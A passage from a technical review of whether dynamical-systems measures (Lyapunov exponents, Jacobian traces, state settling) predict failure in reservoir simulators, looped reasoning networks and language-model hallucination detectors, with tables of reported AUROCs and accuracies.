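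The Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, shows why. Its exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.6 per unit of time. If two states now differ slightly along the most contracting direction, they were about 1,500 times as far apart half a time unit ago. The reservoir still carries traces of that earlier difference. If its largest conditional exponent is −5, the traces fade by a factor of only 12 in that time, so they are still about 120 times as large as the present difference. The ratio is larger for times further back. To get the −14.6 right, the simulator needs the reservoir's state to vary smoothly with the present state of the Lorenz system, and these traces prevent that. If the exponent is −20, the traces fade by a factor of about 22,000 and the problem disappears.

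An earlier reservoir computer by Jaideep Pathak and colleagues reproduced the positive and zero exponents of the Lorenz system but not the negative one, though its attractor otherwise looked right. Hart also found that the largest conditional exponent depends strongly on the spectral radius of the reservoir's connection matrix, and a small spectral radius generally works better for this task.

A learned model can also have low prediction error at each step and still get the long-run behavior wrong. For example, the chaotic rule $x \to 4x(1-x)$ has a long-run average of 0.5 from almost every starting point between 0 and 1. A path that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there, but the slope at that point is −2, so any small deviation grows. A learned model could copy the rule perfectly except within 0.001 of 0.75, where it always returns 0.75. Its one-step error would never exceed about 0.002, but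 its slope at 0.75 would be 0. After about 1,400 steps on average, the model's state would land within that range and then stay at 0.75, making its long-run average 0.75 instead of 0.5.

The model's final path is also a path of the true rule, but an extremely untypical one. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy develop this idea into a theorem in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024). When a model's one-step predictions and Jacobians are both close to the true ones, a true path stays near the model's path (*shadowing*). If that true path is typical, the model's long-run averages are accurate too. This explains why training a model to match Jacobians as well as states can help. But they found that Jacobian matching still gave the wrong averages in systems where the nearby true paths are untypical with high probability.

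Both studies support a claim about models, and the link between exponents and failure is close to a theorem because the task is to reproduce dynamics, so a simulator with the wrong exponents has failed by definition. Exponents have no comparable link to the correct label for a handwritten digit.

Simulators also count against the hypothesis that one score predicts failure everywhere. A network that predicts text does best when its largest exponent is just below zero. A reservoir that copies the Lorenz system needs strongly negative conditional exponents while it receives the system's signal. Once it runs on its own predictions, its largest exponent should be about 0.9, because the Lorenz system is chaotic and a stable simulator would not reproduce it.

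### Single attempts

None of these studies compares failed and successful attempts by one network at the same task. A trained classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, and a recurrent network without noise repeats its path exactly. Driscoll and colleagues trained with noise in the inputs and in every unit, so their networks could in principle succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but they turned the noise off to study the fixed points. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy's theory comes closest to such a comparison, since whether the shadowing path is typical can depend on where a run starts. But they treat the probability of a typical path as a property of the true system and give no score for telling good starting points from bad ones.

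## Do the measures predict when longer computation helps or harms a looped model?

In small looped networks, a state that settles is good evidence that extra loops will do no harm. It is weaker evidence that they will help, and it does not show that the answer is right. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained several hundred looped networks, measured the dynamics of each, and ran them for up to eight times as many loops as in training.

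### Harder problems of the same size

Harder problems often have larger inputs, and a network can fail on a larger input for reasons unrelated to its dynamics. In their main experiments, Viakhirev and colleagues therefore kept the input size fixed and increased the number of steps needed to reach a solution.

| Task | What makes it harder | Trained on | Tested up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | Share of blank cells | 20%, 35%, 50% | 70% |
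| Reachability in a graph of 16 nodes | Distance to the farthest reachable node | 2, 3 | 12 |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers | Longest run of carries | 2, 4 | 28 |

In the reachability task, the network has to mark every node reachable from a given start node. A run of carries occurs in sums like 9999 + 1, where each digit depends on the carry from the digit to its right.

Viakhirev and colleagues compared their own recipe, versions of it with one component removed, and seven existing architectures that they rebuilt and trained on the same data. They trained the networks with 16 loops on 800 problems per difficulty level and counted an answer as correct only if every part was right. They then estimated each trained network's eight largest Lyapunov exponents and used the largest to label the network *settling* (below −0.05 per loop), *drifting* (above 0.05) or *marginal* (in between). At −0.05,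 a small difference between two states halves about every 14 loops.

### Extra loops rarely harm a settling network

The main data on how often extra loops reduce accuracy come from a separate set of 304 runs, whose tasks included mazes. In 164 of them, the network had learned its training problems well enough for a drop in accuracy to show. Of these networks, 17 were settling, 129 were marginal and 18 were drifting. No settling network was more than 0.004 less accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 128 loops than at its best number of loops. But 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than 0.1, and the largest loss was 0.98.

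The label is better at identifying networks that will keep their accuracy than networks that will lose it. About 70% of the networks that didn't settle lost 0.1 or less in accuracy. By these counts, flagging every network that didn't settle would predict losses above 0.1 with an AUROC of only about 0.57, because few of the unharmed networks settled. Drifting networks also lost accuracy less often than marginal ones, so the risk did not rise steadily with the largest exponent.

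Seventeen networks is also a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate of harm among settling networks could be as high as 16%, and they are not independent, because many share a task and a design and differ only in the random seed. When Viakhirev and colleagues resampled whole groups of such runs, the rate of harm was still 14 percentage points higher in networks outside the settling group (confidence interval 6 to 24). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

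The threshold of 0.05 is another weak point. Relabelling the networks with thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10 did not change how the three groups ranked by how much extra loops helped, but that check did not cover how much extra loops harmed. The threshold also splits the successful networks. Nineteen runs on tasks like Sudoku solved harder problems than they had trained on, and their median largest exponent was −0.047, so at least ten of them count as marginal.

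### Extra loops help less reliably

The next table shows accuracy at the first difficulty level beyond training, with 16 loops and then with the best number of loops up to 128. The number in brackets is the largest drop in accuracy at any difficulty level from the best number of loops to 128.

| Network | Sudoku | Reachability | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.19 → 0.34 (0) | 0.92 → 0.92 (0) | 0.13 → 0.17 (0.05) |
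| Recipe without its fixed-point term | 0.01 → 0.03 (0.04) | 0.97 → 0.97 (0.37) | 0.14 → 0.15 (0.81) |
| Tiny Recursive Model style | 0.14 → 0.21 (0) | 0.55 → 0.56 (0.01) | 0.80 → 0.82 (0.02) |
| Universal Transformer style | 0.00 → 0.00 (0.18) | 0.28 → 0.28 (0.09) | 0.66 → 0.72 (0.59) |

The second accuracy in each pair is somewhat inflated, because Viakhirev and colleagues chose the best number of loops using the test problems. Extra loops had little chance to help on reachability, since even the hardest problems need fewer than 16 steps. No architecture was best on every task. The full recipe settled on Sudoku and gained most from extra loops there, but on addition the network that settled was the one in the style of the Tiny Recursive Model, a small looped puzzle solver. Its answers to problems with 16-step carries stopped changing after about 15 loops, close to the number of steps those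 problems require.

At the first unseen Sudoku difficulty, only 6% of the puzzles have a unique solution, so Viakhirev and colleagues accepted any legal grid. The recipe solved 34% of the puzzles by that standard, but only 6% of its answers matched the grid from which the puzzle was made. Most of the gain therefore came from completing a grid legally, which is a different skill from deducing the only possible solution.

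Twenty-five networks trained with 8 loops mostly failed a stricter test on addition, which used problems with carry runs of 16 and 28. Only one network got more than half of the 16-step problems right, and none did so on the 28-step problems. Settling kept accuracy from falling, but it did not let the networks continue an algorithm past the depth at which they had learned it. Across all tasks together, the link between settling and gains from extra loops was also not significant after accounting for groups of similar runs.

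### Telling right from wrong among settled networks

The spread of the exponents, here the largest minus the eighth, did better at identifying networks that solve harder problems. Across the 304 runs, its AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.851 for accuracy on the training problems, which requires no knowledge of the dynamics. The absolute size of the largest exponent scored 0.390, worse than guessing, because the networks that contracted most strongly were not the ones that extrapolated.

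Among networks that settled, the spread of the exponents separated those that extrapolated from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.872. With the full recipe on Sudoku, the spread was 0.41, compared with at most 0.08 in networks that settled on wrong answers. Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that an algorithm needs directions with different roles, with information lost quickly along some and slowly along others. This is plausible, and one experiment fits it. When they added many transformed copies of the training puzzles, networks trained with the recipe still settled, but their exponents became more alike and their accuracy on harder Sudokus fell from 0.34 to 0.05.

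However, the 0.872 is probably too high, because the spread was the best of many measures tried on these runs. No single cut-off works for every task either, since networks that succeeded at the reachability task had spreads of only 0.07 to 0.14.

All of these scores compare trained networks. To compare problems, Viakhirev and colleagues trained a classifier, in effect a probe, on five properties of the state's path, such as its length and how much it settled. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 on Sudoku and 0.91 on reachability. Correct answers tended to come from shorter paths that settled more. But a good part of these AUROCs may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

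### Four ways to fail

Viakhirev and colleagues sort the failures into four modes, each with its own signature. The examples here are from Sudoku.

| Failure mode | A change that produces it | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stop adding the puzzle back into the state before each update | Largest singular value of 1.0000, and an answer that stops changing after two loops at every difficulty | Solves no harder puzzles |
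| Marginal | Use a generic recurrence | Nearly normal Jacobian, with largest singular value and spectral radius both 1.000 | Accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Drift | Remove the fixed-point term | Largest exponent of +0.10, and a path ten times as long as the full recipe's | Extra loops hurt |
| Settled but wrong | Remove the links along rows, columns and boxes | All eight exponents close to −0.17 | Solves nothing |

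No single number identifies all four modes. The largest exponent is close to zero in both the identity and marginal modes, even though the state barely moves in the identity mode and wanders a long way in the marginal mode. Successful networks and networks that settle on a wrong answer both have a negative exponent.

This is the best support so far for the hypothesis that particular measures are associated with particular failure modes. But it only describes the runs it was drawn from and makes no predictions about new networks.

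### Switching the regime on and off

The strongest part of the study is an intervention that removes only one training term, a penalty on the distance the state moves in its last loop. This penalty pushes the network to make its answer a fixed point. Without it, the largest exponent rose from −0.06 to +0.10, while the architecture, the data and the largest singular value stayed the same. Accuracy on the first unseen Sudoku level fell from 0.34 to 0.03. On reachability the best accuracy stayed high, but at some difficulty levels the network lost up to 0.37 of it by 128 loops.

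Adding the term to a generic recurrence also raised its accuracy on the harder addition problems from 12% to 88%. Without the term, the recurrence lost most of its accuracy when it ran longer, but with the term it lost none.

A comparison of different architectures could not show this, because some third factor could make a better architecture both settle and score well. Here the networks differ by one term, and the regime and the effect of extra loops change together in both directions. The results also depend on the term's weight. On addition, at a weight of zero, the largest exponent was +0.04 and the networks lost about 0.9 in accuracy. At 0.005 they began to settle and stopped losing accuracy, but still solved few harder problems. Accuracy on those rose only at higher weights, reaching between 0.60 and 0.97 at 0.02.

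Viakhirev and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the answer instead of the state. On reachability, this gave nearly the same best accuracy as the recipe, but at some difficulty levels the model lost almost all of that accuracy by 128 loops. Training the answer to stop changing while the state keeps moving is evidently not enough to preserve accuracy over many loops.

Viakhirev and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the term acts only through the regime. The term changes the weights, so it may also change the decision margins or the procedure the network has learned. It also comes close to training for the outcome itself, because small moves keep an answer from changing under the stabilisation proposition discussed earlier. And settling can reduce the harm from longer computation without improving accuracy on harder problems. With a weight of 1.0, Sudoku networks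 settled very strongly and solved all their training puzzles but no harder ones. Adding the term to two other architectures changed the largest exponent from positive to negative in all 40 comparisons and reduced the harm on addition. Accuracy on harder additions rose from 0.28 to 0.49 in one architecture but fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in the other.

Other ways of producing the same regime have the same effect to some extent, which strengthens the evidence that the regime itself matters. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) took a looped language model with 140 million parameters and replaced the matrix that carries the state from loop to loop with a single number. They trained versions with this number set from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 loops. At 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops, while the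 stable versions' predictions held steady. The number sets only the linear part of the update, so it doesn't determine the whole Jacobian, but it controls the dynamics more directly than a penalty does.

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied how many loops the error signal passes back through during training. When the signal passed through all five loops, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by over 25%. When the signal passed through only the last two, the increase was at most 2%. They treat this stable perplexity as a sign that the model's state is near a fixed point. Because they infer the regime from performance instead of measuring it separately, the result is weaker evidence that the regime predicts performance.

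### Why the largest singular value is a correlate but not a lever

In the study by Viakhirev and colleagues, amplification in successful networks was temporary because their spectral radius was below 1, even though their largest singular value of about 4 to 5 might suggest instability. The largest singular value was about 5.6 in the recipe with and without the fixed-point term, although one version settled and the other drifted. In the useless identity mode, it was exactly 1.

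In the two-by-two example with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), reducing the 4 would lower the largest singular value and weaken the second number's effect on the first, but would not change the long-run rate of decay. Viakhirev and colleagues argue that capping the largest singular value would do similar damage in a trained network.

Their experiment tests a related claim by controlling how much the Jacobian stretches random directions. Keeping the stretch factor at 0.5 was harmless and left the largest singular value near 4. Forcing it to 2 or more raised the largest singular value to between 14 and 33, and the networks no longer learned. This shows that most directions have to shrink, but not what happens when one caps only the most stretched direction.

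Controlling the spectral radius has helped in a larger model. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Ouro, a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Blayney and colleagues had found that Ouro's state keeps drifting, unlike the states of the three other models they examined. On grade-school maths problems, Ouro's accuracy after 8 loops was 20.47% below its peak. Yang and colleagues penalised an estimate of the spectral radius and varied the number of loops during training, which cut the drop to 8.26% and raised the peak by 4.01%. Because their method combines the two changes, these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The estimate also comes from a single step of power iteration, so it can be far off for a strongly non-normal matrix.

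### The disputed case of Huginn

Viakhirev and colleagues applied the same measurements to the looped language model Huginn. They followed the state at 2,585 tokens from seven kinds of task, and it did not settle at any of them. They judged this by how far the state moved in each loop, which did not shrink, because normalisation could account for exponents near zero. On simple tests with one-token answers, accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. In a test of carrying digits, accuracy was 0.69 after 8 loops and 0 from 32 loops on, when the model gave the same wrong token for every input.

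Other groups have found that Huginn does settle. Blayney and colleagues used 256 grade-school maths problems to measure how far the state was from its position after 128 loops, and found that this distance shrank quickly for the vast majority of tokens. Huang, Shi and colleagues report that tokens reach an approximate fixed point after different numbers of loops, counting a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% in every later loop. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) also found that the keys and values used by Huginn's attention layers converge over 32 loops. Different prompts may explain part of the conflict. The 2% threshold may also explain part of it, since a state that moves by 1% per loop can still travel a long way in 100 loops. But neither fully explains why the changes shrink in some measurements and not in others, and the single finding that Huginn doesn't settle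 is doubtful because three others contradict it.

Whether Huginn settles affects how to interpret the collapse. If it doesn't settle, it behaves like the marginal networks that extra loops harmed. If it does, extra loops harmed a model that settles, because its state passed through a region that gave the right answer and came to rest in one that gave a wrong answer. Every input ended on the same wrong token, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The stabilisation proposition allows this, because it rules out a change of answer only once the state's remaining path is shorter than the margin.

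One label for the whole model is too coarse, because the effect of extra loops depends on the task. Blayney and colleagues note that Huginn's accuracy on standard benchmarks stays constant or improves beyond its training depth, while on the one-token tests it collapses. Viakhirev and colleagues also found that, among problems of equal difficulty, the loop at which the answer stopped changing didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

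They repaired some of the damage without using correct answers. They added a small set of trainable weights to the looped block and trained the model so that its state after 16 to 128 loops stayed close to the original model's state after 8. The training prompts asked only for the smallest digit or the first letter. On digit copying, which was not a training task, accuracy after 128 loops rose from 0 to 1.00 with all ten random seeds. On repeating letters it rose from 0 to 0.51. On carrying digits it reached 0.60, but the model often gave the same answer regardless of the input, so little of that accuracy came from restored computation.

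The repair never raised accuracy above the model's original best on any task. Anchoring the state at a good depth can therefore preserve an answer, but it doesn't make the extra loops useful. The repair also lowered accuracy on tasks that resembled the training prompts but asked for the opposite. Training on the smallest-digit task cut accuracy at finding the largest digit from 0.58 to below 0.10.

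### Reasoners built around attractors

Several teams now design looped models to reach fixed points, which allows further tests of the same link. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and running sums of bits. In models without normalisation at the end of each loop, he measured the spectral radius of the step that combines the current state with the original problem. Accuracy was much lower on all three tasks when this radius was above 1. Higher learning rates also raised the radius, so less careful training could also explain the lower accuracy. In models with normalisation, every state that converged on Sudoku had a full-loop spectral radius below 1, as expected of states that converge. Labovich treats stability as necessary for extra loops to be reliable, but not sufficient for correct answers.

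*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that loops until the relative change in its state falls below a tolerance. It solved 94.2% of a set of very hard Sudokus and used more loops on puzzles with more blank cells, so the time it takes to settle reflects how hard the puzzle is. Some states circled a fixed point without reaching it, and the team corrected this with damping, which moves the state only part of the way at each step. For example, if an eigenvalue of the Jacobian is −1.2, each full step overshoots the fixed point and the error in that direction grows. A half-step replaces the eigenvalue with 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1, so the error shrinks tenfold at each step. Damping does not move the fixed point, so it cannot correct a wrong one. Once this model settles, more computation is unlikely to change its answer.

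Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, use settling to choose between answers. They trained a model with random starting states and a little noise in each loop. Raising the number of outer iterations from the 16 used in training to 64 increased its accuracy on hard Sudokus from 86.4% to 93.0%, and making 128 attempts per puzzle from different starting states increased it to 99.8%. They report that error closely tracks the *residual*, the distance the state would move in one more loop. But much of the evidence for this compares small computing budgets with large ones, and almost any quantity that improves with more loops would also track error in that comparison.

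Their results do not necessarily hold under other training conditions. When Viakhirev and colleagues rebuilt this design and trained it on their 800 puzzles per level, it solved only 1% of the harder Sudokus. The design includes a penalty on movement, which training had failed to bring down. Removing the penalty raised the share solved to 34%. The penalty had helped other networks, but here it hurt performance, and including it in the training objective did not ensure that the state would settle.

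Choosing among starting states is the closest this work comes to comparing attempts at the same problem. Huang, Geng and Kolter picked the attempt with the smallest residual over its last few iterations and compared its answer with the majority vote across attempts. In their fully trained model, choosing by residual did at least as well as the vote with the same number of attempts. In the baseline, trained without random starts or noise, it could do worse, because some attempts settled firmly on wrong grids. Whether to trust the most settled attempt therefore depends on how the model was trained, which one can't tell from the residual alone.

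## Do the measures predict wrong answers from language models?

Several measures taken inside language models predict wrong answers better than chance, but none is a Jacobian of the model's whole state. The studies that come closest to measuring such a Jacobian did not test whether it predicts wrong answers. The other studies used the Jacobian of one component, a score loosely based on a theorem about Jacobians, or the distance the state moves from token to token.

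### Jacobians and exponents without a test of prediction

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured Jacobians inside a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured two parts of each layer separately: the feed-forward block, which processes each token by itself, and attention, which moves information between tokens. In every layer, the largest singular value of each part was above 1, which means that the part can amplify some small disturbances. Normalisation counteracts this growth. When they disturbed one token's vector and followed the disturbance through complete layers, it grew quickly in the first few, held steady in the middle and shrank in the last ones. They found the same pattern in a second model, Phi-4-mini.

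Jaca and colleagues also measured how a disturbance changes as the model generates tokens. They added a tiny random change to the vectors that represent the prompt, had the model always pick its most likely token, and compared pairs of runs. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states stayed small or shrank. Then the disturbance changed one token, and the runs quickly separated. The fitted Lyapunov exponent is negative if the fit stops before that token and positive if it continues past it. They conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

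As a substitute, the study counts the tokens until two runs first differ. This number depends on how far back attention can reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very short windows, they separated almost immediately. With medium windows, they never separated, because the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window while both runs were still producing the same text. With long windows, they separated again, but later. The count is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but two runs can use different words and reach the same answer. The study did not score any answers, so it describes trajectories but does not predict errors.

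In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) define a *quasi-Lyapunov exponent* as the average rate per layer at which one chosen change grows, unlike the largest Lyapunov exponent, which tracks the change that is amplified most. They changed a single number in one token's vector and compared that change with the resulting change in each number at the next layer. In their example, which used the input "Cats are animals", changes mostly shrank in the shallow layers and grew markedly in the deeper ones.

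Comparing individual numbers can mislead. Each of the model's vectors has 5,120 numbers. If a change of 0.01 in one number becomes a change of 0.001 in all of them, every number counts as converging, even though the change in the vector is about seven times as long.

In a second experiment, which did measure correct answers, Li and colleagues set the 5% of activations closest to zero in every layer to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by over 20%. They interpret this as the sensitivity to initial conditions that defines chaos, but changing every layer is a much larger intervention than a small change to the starting state. The experiment shows that this kind of damage causes errors, but not that the exponent predicts them, because they did not compare exponents between questions the model got right and wrong. They also suggest that hallucinations (fluent but false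 statements) arise where small deviations grow fastest, but this is only an interpretation.

### The Jacobian of the attention weights

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, did test an exact Jacobian against correct answers, but it covers only a small part of the computation. An attention head gives each token it can see a score $x_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights $p_i$ that add up to 1. The derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores are

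$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (i \ne j).$$

The trace of this Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2 = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The trace is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. For four equal weights, it is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. Calculating the trace requires only the weights that the model has already produced, with no derivatives, and adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The method, HeadEntropy, averages the trace over tokens and then over all heads.

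Whether a head with diffuse attention counts as sensitive depends on how this Jacobian is summarized. The trace equals the sum of the singular values, but the largest singular value for $n$ equal weights is only $1/n$. A head that attends equally to 100 tokens has a trace of 0.99, close to the maximum, and a largest singular value of 0.01. For a focused head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, both summaries are 0.18. The diffuse head is therefore over five times as sensitive as the focused one by the trace, but 18 times less sensitive by the largest singular value.

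Ostmeier and colleagues chose the trace because they reasoned that further training should barely change an attention pattern that training has already settled. An answer that relies on unsettled patterns is then less likely to have support in the training data. They tested this on five checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, with 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, the trace fell further on the 10% of questions whose answers the model had learned most than on the middle 80%. The difference was consistent but very small, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the trace measures only part of how much training would change an attention head, because the change also depends on the error signal that reaches the head.

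The main test used five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five datasets covering trivia, questions about supplied passages, medical multiple choice, fact checking and mathematics. A high trace was chosen beforehand as the sign of an error. HeadEntropy's average AUROC was 0.736. The next-best score that needs no training, an attention statistic from an earlier method called LLM-Check, reached 0.685. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.646.

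The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | HeadEntropy | LLM-Check attention score | Token entropy | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.580 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.628 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.576 | 0.465 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.723 | 0.522 |

HeadEntropy is clearly best on the three Qwen3 models. It is little better than guessing on Llama, the only one of the five models that does not write out its thinking first, and token entropy is the only useful training-free score there. ICR, which tracks how the layers update the hidden state, is the best score on Gemma, but it gets 0.271 on Qwen3-1.7B, so it ranks answers in the wrong direction on that model. This counts against the hypothesis that one scalar with a fixed direction predicts failure in every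 system.

Training a probe on the traces of individual heads raised the AUROC to 0.867 on the dataset used for training, about the same as a probe on hidden states (0.868). On other datasets, the advantage over the untrained average disappeared, with 0.739 for a transferred probe and 0.736 for the average. The paper's summary attributes the 0.739 to a hidden-state probe, but its detailed results give about 0.74 for the transferred HeadEntropy probe and only 0.62 for the one on hidden states. Learning which heads matter therefore seems to help only on the dataset used for training.

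Response length may explain part of HeadEntropy's success. Ostmeier and colleagues limited responses to 768 tokens and removed the truncated ones from the training data but not from the test data. A response that stops before giving an answer will count as wrong, and any measure that changes with length can detect it. On the medical questions, Qwen3-8B's thinking averaged 505 tokens, so a fair number of responses probably hit the limit. Its accuracy was 39%, compared with 50% for Llama. HeadEntropy did best on mathematics (0.879) and the medical questions (0.806), and scored between 0.63 and 0.69 on the other three datasets. Attention can also spread more widely when there are more tokens. The comparison didn't include a baseline that counts tokens, which would show how much of the score comes from length.

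Even without this problem, we could infer little about the Jacobian of the whole state from this result. The trace describes how the weights respond to the scores, but not how the scores respond to the state or what the attended tokens contribute. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same vector, the trace is 0.5, but shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. The softmax Jacobian's largest singular value can never exceed 0.5, but Jaca and colleagues found that the full attention block's was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

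### A bound on errors and the score that replaced it

Zeng and colleagues base their HalluGuard score on a theorem about the product of Jacobians over a whole response. They represent answers as vectors. Let $u^*$ be the correct answer, $u$ the model's answer, and $\bar u$ the average of all the answers it might give to the same question. Then

$$\|u^* - u\| \le \|u^* - \bar u\| + \|u - \bar u\|.$$

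They attribute the distance from the correct answer to the average to flaws in what the model learned, and the distance from the average to the actual answer to unstable reasoning. The bound on the reasoning part is proportional to $e^{\beta T} - 1$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $e^{\beta T}$ is an upper limit on the largest singular value of the product of all $T$ step Jacobians. If each step can stretch a change by a factor of 1.1, the product can stretch it by up to about 13,800 after 100 tokens. This is a worst case, so a large bound does not imply large errors.

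Zeng and colleagues did not compute the step Jacobians of their large models because they consider this intractable. Computing the full matrices is intractable, but the bound needs only their largest singular values. Jaca and colleagues estimated such a value for attention over a whole text, using 50 rounds of power iteration on a single modest graphics card. A direct test of the bound therefore looks feasible, at least in small models.

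HalluGuard instead samples ten answers to each question and takes the vector that a middle layer produces for the last token of each. From these vectors it builds a matrix $K$ that reflects how the answers relate to one another. The score is

$$\det(K) + \log \sigma_{\max} - \log \kappa^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ stands for the largest singular value of any step Jacobian, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of $K$'s largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Once the answers exist, the calculation takes less than a millisecond. That is too short to differentiate a model with billions of parameters, so the value used for $\sigma_{\max}$ presumably also comes from the ten vectors.

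The signs in this formula don't agree with the theory. According to the paper, errors can be larger when either $\sigma_{\max}$ or $\kappa$ is larger, so a risk score should add both terms and a reliability score should subtract both. HalluGuard adds one and subtracts the other. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 4 and $\kappa$ is 2, the terms cancel and the score is the same as when both are 1, although the theory allows larger errors. The paper is also inconsistent about the determinant. The bound on errors from flawed knowledge falls as $\det(K)$ grows in the main text, but rises in the appendix. HalluGuard may still predict errors, but its success would not confirm the theorem.

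Two further checks provide little support for the theorem. In the first, on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), the last two terms of the score rose with the true size of the step Jacobians over the first 18 tokens, but Zeng and colleagues do not report whether the true Jacobians were larger before wrong answers. In the second, they compared the bound with errors they simulated by adding noise to the theory's own two components, so the close match in shape is unsurprising.

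As a detector, HalluGuard had the highest AUROC in most comparisons with 11 other methods, across ten benchmarks and nine models. How well it did depends on who or what decides that an answer is wrong. One set of labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, and another from a language model acting as a judge. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, the AUROCs were:

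| Model | Labels from word overlap | Labels from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.755 | 0.624 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.801 | 0.710 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.823 | 0.649 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.846 | 0.718 |

Word overlap can count a correct answer as wrong because it uses different words from the reference. When a question allows many wordings, the ten answers may also vary more, so part of the higher AUROC could come from differences in wording rather than errors. Another method, Inside, is based on EigenScore, which measures how widely sampled answers spread in the model's internal space. With GPT-2 and the judge's labels, HalluGuard barely beat Inside (0.624 against 0.620). Its lead was larger with QwQ-32B (0.718 against 0.661).

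Another experiment used the HalluGuard score to guide beam search, in which a program keeps several partial answers and repeatedly chooses which to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 81.0% of the MATH-500 problems with this search, compared with 72.7% without it. Beam search also helped with most of the other scores, and the best of them reached 78.0%. HalluGuard's advantage over that score is 15 problems out of 500, and chance could account for much of it. It's also unclear how a score defined for a set of ten answers ranks single candidates. Still, this experiment comes closest to testing whether HalluGuard distinguishes better attempts from worse ones at the same problem.

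### Movement of the state and length of the answer

In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured how far the state moves. Their measure, StALT, is less like a Jacobian than the other measures because it records only the path that the state took. At each layer, it takes the distance between the vectors of two successive tokens. It then averages these distances over the layers, giving more weight to layers that change the token's own vector more, and averages the results over the whole response.

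Suppose a model has two layers. The first changes the current token's vector by 2 and the second by 0. A softmax turns these numbers into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the vectors of successive tokens are 5 apart in the first layer and 1 apart in the second, the current token contributes 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 4.52.

Furuya and Tanimura designed the measure after seeing that correct answers from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, involved larger movements than incorrect ones. They then applied it to seven other models without any training. Three of the test datasets, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, played no part in the design, so the results on them are predictions on held-out data.

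In these reasoning models, correct answers tended to come with more movement, so a rule that treats more movement as riskier would rank answers the wrong way round. Looped models might suggest the opposite, since their correct answers tended to come from shorter paths that settled. But the two kinds of movement are not equivalent. A looped model works on the same input throughout, while a language model receives a new token at every step, so part of its movement reflects changes in the text.

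StALT's AUROCs on MATH-500 look respectable until one compares them with the number of tokens in the response, counting longer responses as riskier:

| Model | StALT | Token count | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
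| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Across all seven models and the three held-out datasets, token count did better than StALT in 12 of 21 comparisons, StALT did better in six, and they tied in three. To check whether StALT simply reflects length, Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 by length. StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, so it contains some information that length does not. But this check covered only one model on one dataset, and counting tokens doesn't require access to the model's internals.

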